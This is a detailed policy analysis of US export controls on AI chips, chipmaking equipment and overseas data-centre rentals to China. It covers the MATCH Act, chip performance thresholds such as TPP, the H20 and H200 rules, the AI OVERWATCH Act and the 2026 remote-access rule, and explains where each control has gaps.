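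Lists of factories work badly for equipment because the same DUV machine can print a 28-nanometre chip for a car or, with more exposures, a 7-nanometre AI chip. McGuire describes unlisted factories affiliated with Huawei across the street from listed ones. SMIC presents several new sites as 28-nanometre plants, but he cites evidence that they are working on more advanced production. The owner of an unlisted plant could also buy a machine and move it. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that this is why the sponsors want to cover whole companies.

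A chipmaker can sometimes make more AI chips without moving any machines between plants. Suppose SMIC has a listed factory that makes both AI chips and ordinary phone chips. If it buys DUV machines for a new, unlisted plant and sends the phone orders there, the old factory can use all its machines for AI chips. Every machine stays where its export licence requires, and an inspector at the new plant would find only phone chips.

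BIS has tried to fix the list-based approach with its Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. It suspended the rule for a year in November 2025. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* explains that the rule was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS postponed it again. Ownership tests help with subsidiaries but not with nominally independent firms.

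McGuire would rather block exports to all of China of any machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the only size that makers of advanced chips use. This rule would be easy to check because a customs officer would need to know only the machine's specification. It would also block much of the equipment that China buys to make ordinary chips. McGuire welcomes this because he also wants to stop China from dominating the market for older chips, but it would be a drawback for someone who cares only about AI.

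### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would write a narrower version of this approach into law. Both April versions, the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) and the House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require US officials to identify chokepoint equipment and the Chinese factories that warrant full restrictions. The officials would then ask allied supplier countries to adopt equivalent controls. If an ally hadn't done so by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to that country's exports.

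Under the Senate bill's unusually exact test, equipment counts as a chokepoint unless Chinese and other adversary producers can meet 75% of demand in their own countries with machines as good as the market leader's. "As good" means that an advanced chipmaker based elsewhere, choosing a machine for mass production, would be indifferent between the two or prefer the adversary's. A Chinese machine that works but is slow would therefore not end the control. The bill covers all immersion DUV machines from the start, along with the tools that etch and fill vertical connections through silicon, which memory makers need to build HBM.

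| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing at covered factories | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, no policy of refusal |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

CXMT and YMTC are China's main memory makers, and Hua Hong is a foundry. Both versions also cover Chinese toolmakers and any Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips, whether or not its owner is named. Both make it possible for foreign companies to keep supplying the plants they already own in China.

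The MATCH Act would enforce the deadline through the foreign direct product rule. BIS already applies this rule to foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US content, or even a single chip made with US tools. McGuire considers it nearly impossible to design a machine that the rule doesn't cover. But BIS exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Act would end the exemption for an ally that misses the deadline, and ASML could then face fines or lose access to US technology if it kept selling.

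Negotiators have since softened the ban on servicing. According to Eastland, toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would no longer be barred outright. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the result would be close to the original Senate bill, but if it approves them routinely, toolmakers could keep servicing China's existing machines. A future administration could switch between these policies without asking Congress, which is the discretion the bill's sponsors wanted to remove.

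### Resistance from allies

The Dutch government has openly opposed the MATCH Act. *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that his main priority was getting the act out of the defence bill. Dutch members of parliament also wrote to Congress, warning that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's summary of the letter in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

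Four days after Sjoerdsma's speech, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, as saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are based there. Japan has been quieter, though Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported in April that neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had commented publicly on the bill.

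Šefčovič also said that European controls don't leak. McGuire could accept that and still object, because his complaint is about sales that Dutch and Japanese law allows. The two disagree about which sales to restrict and who should decide. McGuire cites a congressional investigation which found that ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese entities that US firms couldn't supply between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by only half.

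Past cases give some support to both pressure and negotiation. In the EUV case, US lobbying worked without a law behind it. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan commentary against the bill, cites a second case as proof that flexible pressure works. In 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, from Washington. But that case began with the United States claiming authority over Dutch machines, much as the MATCH Act would.

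The same commentary makes a better argument about bargaining. If the Dutch prime minister offered to immediately stop servicing the best ASML machines at several advanced Chinese factories in exchange for continued sales to some older plants, a US president might reasonably prefer that to a wider ban that takes longer to work. Under the MATCH Act, the president could accept the offer only if it had the same practical effect as US controls. This fixed standard makes the US threat more credible but leaves the president less room to bargain.

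McGuire replies that years of negotiation have left the gaps open. He would suspend the exemption first and restore it for each country that matches US rules, as Washington did with its controls on Russia in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because most of those allies wanted to punish Russia anyway. He also notes that US toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted Chinese factories in the three months after the foreign direct product rule began to cover their overseas subsidiaries. This shows that the rule works on American companies, but it is weaker evidence of how ASML would behave if its own government told it to keep selling. Washington would also find it hard to punish ASML severely, because TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips.

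### Lost sales

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The three large American toolmakers had combined sales of $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Opponents cited in the Hindustan Times piece argue that these sales fund the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. If they are right, controls that protect that lead now could eventually shrink it by reducing research funding.

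ASML has become less dependent on China, which supplied around 30% of its revenue in 2025 and 19% in the first nine months of 2026. Losing its Chinese sales would still be serious, but less so than two years ago. Supporters often respond that American firms have already given up business that their Dutch and Japanese rivals took over. Applying equal rules to all of them would address that complaint, but it would not restore any firm's research budget.

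Restricting DUV machines would also hurt other chip buyers. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and couldn't expand that production without more of these machines. The White House has reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. But the same DUV machine can make both older and advanced chips, so exempting older factories would again give China a way to get equipment for advanced ones.

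Controls also give China an incentive to build its own machines. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of sales of chipmaking tools in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Much of that rise happened while foreign machines were still widely available, so continued sales don't prevent substitution. A ban would probably speed it up, though less in lithography than in etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges Chinese tools to be at or near the necessary standard.

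### Buying ahead of the rules

Buyers can weaken controls on equipment and memory by stockpiling before the controls take effect. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times piece, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The MATCH Act has been public since April 2026, and its deadlines would let allied firms keep selling for up to another 240 days under the Senate version or 300 under the House version. The drafters anticipated stockpiling, so an extension would require officials to explain to Congress what they had done to prevent it.

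The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory show how expensive a short delay can be. BIS defined the controlled product by its memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres, and set the limit at 2. Each of the H100's five stacks delivers about 670 gigabytes per second from roughly 115 square millimetres:

Memory bandwidth density = 670 ÷ 115 ≈ 5.8

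The limit covered every kind of HBM then in production, and the foreign direct product rule extended it to stacks made in South Korea. The limit applies to separate stacks, but once a manufacturer has joined the memory to a processor, the rules for AI chips apply instead.

BIS announced the rule on 2 December but gave companies until the 31st to comply, and Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month. If the rule had taken effect immediately, it would have stopped many of those shipments, though rumours of the controls had been circulating for months and Chinese firms were already buying before December.

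Stockpiled memory runs out because each stack goes into one chip, so a late control on memory still works once the reserve is gone, and acting late mainly delays the effect. A stockpiled lithography machine, however, can print wafers for many years, so a late control on machines mostly limits growth in production capacity, unless the government can also cut off parts and servicing. The softened servicing clause therefore matters more now than it would have in 2022, when China had far fewer machines.

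### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Foundries are a different kind of chokepoint, because the foundry stays in Taiwan and only its chips cross the border. Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

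Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave a sense of the scale in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Government officials had told the centre that TSMC made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two such dies in one package, so 2 million dies could make up to 1 million chips. Allen reported that about three-quarters survived the packaging process. With a commonly reported speed of 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, or 79% of an H100's:

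1,000,000 × 0.75 × 0.79 ≈ 590,000 H100-equivalents

A failure involving one foundry may therefore have given China more computing power, on paper, than all 452,000 smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's April estimate. Huawei also needed memory. Each 910C takes eight stacks of HBM, so a million of them would need 8 million stacks, only slightly more than Samsung's estimated shipments in December 2024. The foundry and memory failures together helped Huawei much more than either would have alone.

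TSMC was careless, but it was also in a difficult position, because a foundry may never see the finished product and its customer can understate the chip's performance or hide the real buyer. BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. Under its due-diligence rule, a foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled AI chip.

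The foundry could overcome the presumption in two main ways. One was to make the chip for a designer that BIS had approved, or that counted as authorised because it was based in a trusted country and submitted to checks. The other was for the foundry, or an approved packaging company outside China, to attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS chose a transistor count because the foundry can estimate it without trusting its customer, by multiplying the die's area by the density of its own manufacturing process. TSMC fits about 98 million transistors into each square millimetre of the H100. At that density, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at around 305 square millimetres, well under half the H100's area.

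BIS closed this self-certification route in November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies need a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer is approved or authorised. Only firms based in Taiwan or two groups of mostly allied countries can become authorised. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers without individual approval face immediate disruption. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

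Chokepoint controls still need know-your-customer checks. TSMC has far fewer customers than the world's resellers, so BIS can reasonably expect it to investigate each one. But a single customer can order millions of dies, so even if the checks nearly always work, one failure may let a very large number through.

### Concentration and a future agreement

Some supporters of these controls care less about staying ahead of China than about whether governments could agree to limit AI. Such an agreement needs a way to check that each side is complying. Almost nobody can verify a promise about software, which developers can copy and hide. A promise about compute is easier to verify while nearly all chips come from a few factories, because inspectors could count the chips there and track them to data centres.

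Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. Under a companion treaty that he calls a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. The scheme would work only if countries that were refused chips could not buy them from another supplier.

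Barnett worries that every year without records adds more chips that officials might never find. An inspection system that began today at TSMC's factories would miss the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted by April. Sales records would cover many of those, but not the smuggled ones.

The same controls can work against this second aim. If China can't buy chips or machines, it has a stronger reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can inspect or cut off. Once it had one, threatening to refuse supplies would no longer work. Verification could still work, because a handful of Chinese factories would be easier to count than millions of chips, but Beijing would have to allow inspectors into SMIC and Huawei plants, where foreign toolmakers' engineers now work every day.

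## The case for controlling chip sales by performance, country and quantity

Equipment controls need Dutch and Japanese cooperation, and they take years to work fully because factories keep the machines they already have. Advocates of chip controls prefer to restrict the finished chips. Nvidia and a few other US companies design nearly all the AI chips sold outside China, so BIS can regulate those companies directly, and a ban can take effect with the next shipment. These controls can't reach the chips China makes for itself, but in ChinaTalk's April estimate, about two-thirds of China's compute came from foreign-designed chips it had bought, smuggled or rented.

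A chip control can limit how powerful the chips are, which countries may buy them, or how many a seller may ship. Its success depends largely on how easily a designer can build a chip that falls just within the limit, how quickly the limit goes out of date, and how much the permitted sales add up to.

### Speed and interconnect: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell China any chip that met two conditions. Its processing score, calculated much like today's TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and its interconnect, the links that carry data to other chips, had to move at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had clearly fitted these limits to the A100, then Nvidia's main data-centre chip, which performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second:

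624 × 8 = 4,992

The interconnect condition reflected how developers train large models. Thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so chips with slow links spend more time waiting. In theory, China could still buy fast individual chips, but they would work poorly in large groups.

Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100, followed in 2023.

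| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Chinese companies could legally buy any number of A800s for about a year and H800s for about seven months. A seller could pass the 2022 test just by slowing the links between chips, and this mattered less than BIS had hoped because good engineers could make up for much of the loss. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them.

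### TPP and density: the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition and adopted TPP and performance density, which caught both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia responded with the H20. It has a die the size of the H100's, with many of the processing units switched off, and performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

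The less strict of the two control categories begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is about 9% below 3.2. Switching off processing units lowers a chip's TPP, and also its density, because the unused silicon still counts towards the die area. Since BIS no longer measured interconnect speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second.

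BIS didn't measure memory bandwidth either, and here the H20 is better than the H100. This matters most for running finished models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and the chip is serving a single user. The most it can produce is:

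H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

The H100 does the arithmetic for one token in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the H20 does it in about five ten-thousandths. Both chips therefore spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, and the H20's slower arithmetic hardly matters.

A commercial service would handle many users each time the chip reads the weights. In this example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100, so the H100 is still much better for a busy service with short requests. The H20 compares better in long conversations, because the chip has to read extra stored data for each user.

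China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but their combined memory bandwidth matches that of far more H100s:

1,500,000 × 4,000 ÷ 3,350 ≈ 1,790,000

The two figures differ by a factor of eight, and the 2023 test measured only the smaller one. The test also set no limit on how many chips below the threshold Nvidia could sell.

### A limit on memory, and millions of workstation cards

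BIS stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then allowed them again a few months later. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes this as a departure from the long-standing US position that security controls were not negotiable. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s when the Chinese government told companies to stop buying them.

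The April restrictions also limited memory bandwidth to 1,400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and reached 1,398. Chinese companies showed little interest at first, and in September 2025 Beijing told some of them to cancel their orders, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

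A year later, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a similar card, Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, but the buyers mainly want it for running AI models. Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* puts its memory at 84 gigabytes, slightly more than an H100's.

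If each card comes close to 4,800 TPP, where the exemption for chips outside data centres ends, the three companies' orders amount to:

3,000,000 × 4,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 910,000 H100-equivalents

That would be twice ChinaTalk's April estimate for all smuggled chips. China won't get nearly that much soon, because Nvidia has reportedly told partners to expect only 5–10% of what they ordered, or at most about 91,000 H100-equivalents for these three buyers. The cards are also less suitable than data-centre chips for large training clusters. But the rule sets no limit on quantity, so Nvidia's production capacity is what holds the total down.

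Any fixed performance limit also covers a growing number of ordinary products as technology improves. An Nvidia spokesperson complained to Reuters that the controls now cover gaming products released nearly half a decade ago. Some ageing of the limit is useful to a government that wants to preserve a lead, because the chips China may buy fall further behind the best ones each year. The larger problem is that BIS has been slow to correct the rules, taking a year to close the gap that allowed A800 sales and 18 months to act on the H20.

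### The AI Diffusion Rule

A limit on sales to China does little about chips that go to a third country first. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to cover the whole world. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, explains that the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send chips in the stricter performance category to any country. It then divided countries into three groups:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy these chips with few restrictions.
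- Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced near-certain refusal, as did Macau.
- Most other countries could buy a limited amount. Unless a company had special approval, its purchases counted towards a national cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

The cap is easier to picture in H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Approved companies could exceed the limit on certain conditions. A US cloud provider, for instance, had to keep at least half its AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country in the middle group.

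A cap in TPP is harder to design around than a limit on each chip. Selling slower chips doesn't help, because the buyer needs more of them and reaches the same total. But the cap counted only chips in the stricter category, so a country could still buy unlimited H20s. The cap would also have become very tight, since 49,900 H100-equivalents is a quarter of 1% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI had counted worldwide by April 2026. Most large projects in the middle group would have depended on the special approvals.

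Small orders were the rule's weakest point. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and those chips didn't count towards the national cap. The exemption spared universities and small firms a lot of paperwork. But ten buyers that each used it in full for three years would have imported more than the whole cap:

10 × 3 × 1,699 ≈ 51,000

A smuggler would have needed only ten companies that looked unrelated. To stop this, BIS would have had to know who owned every small buyer, a kind of checking that a national cap seems to make unnecessary.

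Most public criticism was about the country groups. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of close allies, so Poland and Portugal were in the same group as India and Saudi Arabia. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia called the rule "self-defeating" and "based on doomer science fiction" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025).

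On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. No country reached its cap, so there is no direct evidence of how well the caps would have worked or how many buyers would have turned to China.

### First refusal for American buyers

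The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have tied the number of chips sold abroad to US demand. Before selling an advanced chip to China or another listed country, a company would have had to offer it to US customers. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes this as a "right of first refusal". The seller would also have had to show that it had no backlog of US orders and wasn't offering foreign buyers better terms. The bill covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and a separate memory-bandwidth test extended it to the H20.

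Supporters argued that because chips were scarce, each one sold to China was one fewer for an American company. Allen made this point to Transformer, saying that demand for Nvidia's chips had far exceeded supply since 2022. Nvidia denied there was a shortage. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors that "everything is sold out", though the company later said he had been talking about cloud rentals.

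The bill would have restricted exports more tightly during a shortage than during a glut. While American buyers were waiting, even a small unfilled order might have held up a large export. Once they had enough, the same chips could have gone to China unless BIS refused the licence on other grounds. This makes sense as industrial policy, but it is a poor way to keep chips from an army, because the threat from a military user doesn't depend on whether American buyers have enough chips.

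The Senate voted 77 to 20 in October 2025 to pass the measure as part of the defence bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). After it was dropped from the final bill, BIS put a weaker version into its January 2026 rule. Under that rule, exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, but American customers have no right to claim the chips.

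### The H200 rule

The performance limits in the January 2026 rule, 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, are just high enough to include AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's H200 is well below both limits. It has the same peak speed as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20.

Under the Federal Register notice, only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory headquartered in the country tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the licence application. This route also allows the US government to collect a 25% tariff, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains.

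BIS sets the volume limit separately for each chip model, at half of what the maker has shipped to US customers, so a chip designed only for China would have an allowance of zero. The limit also remains useful as a chip ages, because the allowance stops growing once American customers have moved to newer models.

But the allowance starts out large because it counts past sales. Khawam writes that the limit would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. He also cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, who doubt that BIS can verify exporters' promises about their customers, because buyers can pass chips on once they are in China. The laboratory's confirmation of what a chip is doesn't show who will be using it a year later. For this reason, McGuire would ban all AI chip sales to China.

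### What China actually bought

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Nvidia initially hoped to send 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock.

By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large imports, according to anonymous sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already gone through the American controls. If Beijing let them in, they would add about a tenth to the roughly 6 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk's November estimate implies.

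Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October for its whole Hopper generation, including the H200. CNA's source put the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server at about $900,000 in October, three times as much as a year before. At the earlier price of $300,000, Nvidia's sales for the quarter would equal about 8,000 servers, or 64,000 chips. This rough estimate is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would cost more than $22 billion at the same price. Nvidia may have sold many of those chips in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the sources may be wrong about the total.

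Nvidia then stopped these shipments altogether. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the decision in November without giving a reason. The rule's volume limit has therefore barely been tested. Beijing kept out far more H200s than it let in, and Nvidia withdrew before exports got close enough to the limit that US officials had to decide how to respond.

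### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks's next bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), would write the line between the H200 and newer chips into law. As introduced in April, it would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a sale of "covered" chips, which include the H200, to China. The department would have to refuse every application for "restricted" chips. A chip is restricted if its TPP is at least 21,000, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 21. The H200's density of 19.4 is just below that density threshold. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, far above the 21,000 threshold.

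Having learned from the H20, the drafters set much lower limits for any chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026, starting at a TPP of 4,800, or less if the chip is dense. Nvidia therefore couldn't cut a Blackwell chip down to 20,000 TPP and sell it as an equivalent of the H200. But these limits don't include memory bandwidth. A new chip with the H20's specifications would be "covered", because the bill's general definition includes any data-centre chip with at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. It would not be "restricted", so the Commerce Department could still approve it.

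The bill also excludes chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres. BIS's current exemption for such chips ends at a TPP of 4,800, but the exclusion in the April bill has no ceiling. BIS could presumably keep its own limit, but the law wouldn't require it to. Given the orders for the RTX PRO 5500, this seems a large gap.

Writing thresholds into law also makes them harder to correct. Under the April text, BIS couldn't change them until two years after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. This would stop a president from quietly raising the limits, but it would also delay a response to the next chip designed to get around them.

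By July the sponsors had put a time limit on the main ban. The version in the Senate's defence bill extends the ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). If that period began in January 2027, it would end in July 2028. Blackwell chips would be well behind the best by then, but could still be valuable to China. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, yet Chinese buyers were still paying triple for it in October.

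The April bill has no numerical cap on covered chips. The Commerce Department would instead have to certify that each licence wouldn't harm the US lead in total computing power. A sale of 10,000 H200s could easily meet that test, yet sixty such sales would equal the stockpile in Hong Kong. A June version in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would also let Congress block a sale by passing a joint resolution. The model is the arms sales law, under which members have introduced about 300 such resolutions without ever stopping a sale. Khawam thinks the informal talks before formal notice of a sale have mattered more than the resolutions, because the State Department usually waits when a senior committee member objects.

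Outside China and the other embargoed countries, the bill would loosen some controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, counts faster exports to allies among the bill's main provisions. "Trusted" US companies could send chips abroad without the usual licences if they kept ownership and control of the chips. They would also have to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, much as the AI Diffusion Rule required of American cloud providers. This would replace a cap on each country with a limit on each company, so the control would depend on how well those companies check who uses their data centres.

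## The case for controlling data centres and their customers

A seller can check who is buying its chips, but the buyer may rent them to a different company every month. Advocates of controls on data centres argue that once chips are available to buy or rent worldwide, a government has to track who uses them.

Recent events support the case for controlling data centres and their customers. ByteDance and Alibaba asked to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without action, according to a House disclosure cited by ChinaTalk. But Chinese companies were already renting about that much compute from other firms, most of it in the same region. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese labs used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The labs could only have rented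 or smuggled those chips.

Since 19 November 2026 the United States has controlled this kind of rental under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule combines a worldwide end-use control with new licences for five countries. The rule's term for AI is "super intelligence", following an executive order.

### The limit of 12 million

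Under the end-use control, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP scores. National Law Review (2026) divided the limit by the TPP of several chips:

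| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kilowatts, so 758 H100s need roughly one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The limit will also cover smaller and smaller sites as chips improve. A provider already reaches it with 28 servers of B300s.

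Only the compute that covered companies can use counts towards the limit. A site with 50,000 H100s stays below it if its Chinese customers have access to 500.

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources and work as one. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to the same Chinese company together provide about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit.

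Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't settle whether operators must combine the computing power rented by separate customers. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, but together they have 14.2 million. If BIS doesn't count them together, a Chinese developer could try to rent through several companies that look unrelated.

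### Know-your-customer checks

A seller can't avoid the control by not asking questions. It must find out how the data centre checks its own customers, keep records of the answers and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership. Holland & Knight thinks they must also cover control, which would matter if a Chinese company ran a business through contracts without owning most of it.

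If a data centre operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt before shipping anything.

The control also applies to companies further down the chain. Suppose a data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean firm, which uses them to train a model for a company in Beijing. The seller of the chips needs a licence if it knows about this, even though the data centre has no Chinese customers. It also needs one if it knows the Singaporean firm merely supplies the Beijing company with models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to have to rewrite their contracts to get this information, and some of their customers may have to do the same.

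### Duties after delivery

Chips that needed no licence when shipped can require one later. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier must warn the recipient of this at the time of sale. If the data centre later starts giving covered companies more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even though no hardware moves. Whoever has the chips then needs the licence, even an operator that played no part in importing them.

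Data centres that were already providing this much compute have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence. Applying by then isn't enough. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule leaves open what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no answer. The rule also doesn't list the factors BIS will consider when it reviews applications case by case.

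The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users, such as the next clip in a video app. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The data centre must provide the compute exclusively for recommendation, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS.

BIS argues that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That may be true of the software, but the chips that run it can often train a language model too. A company that rents out whole servers may know little about what its customers run on them.

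### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule depends much less on what sellers know. Advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a licence, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS will consider how good the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

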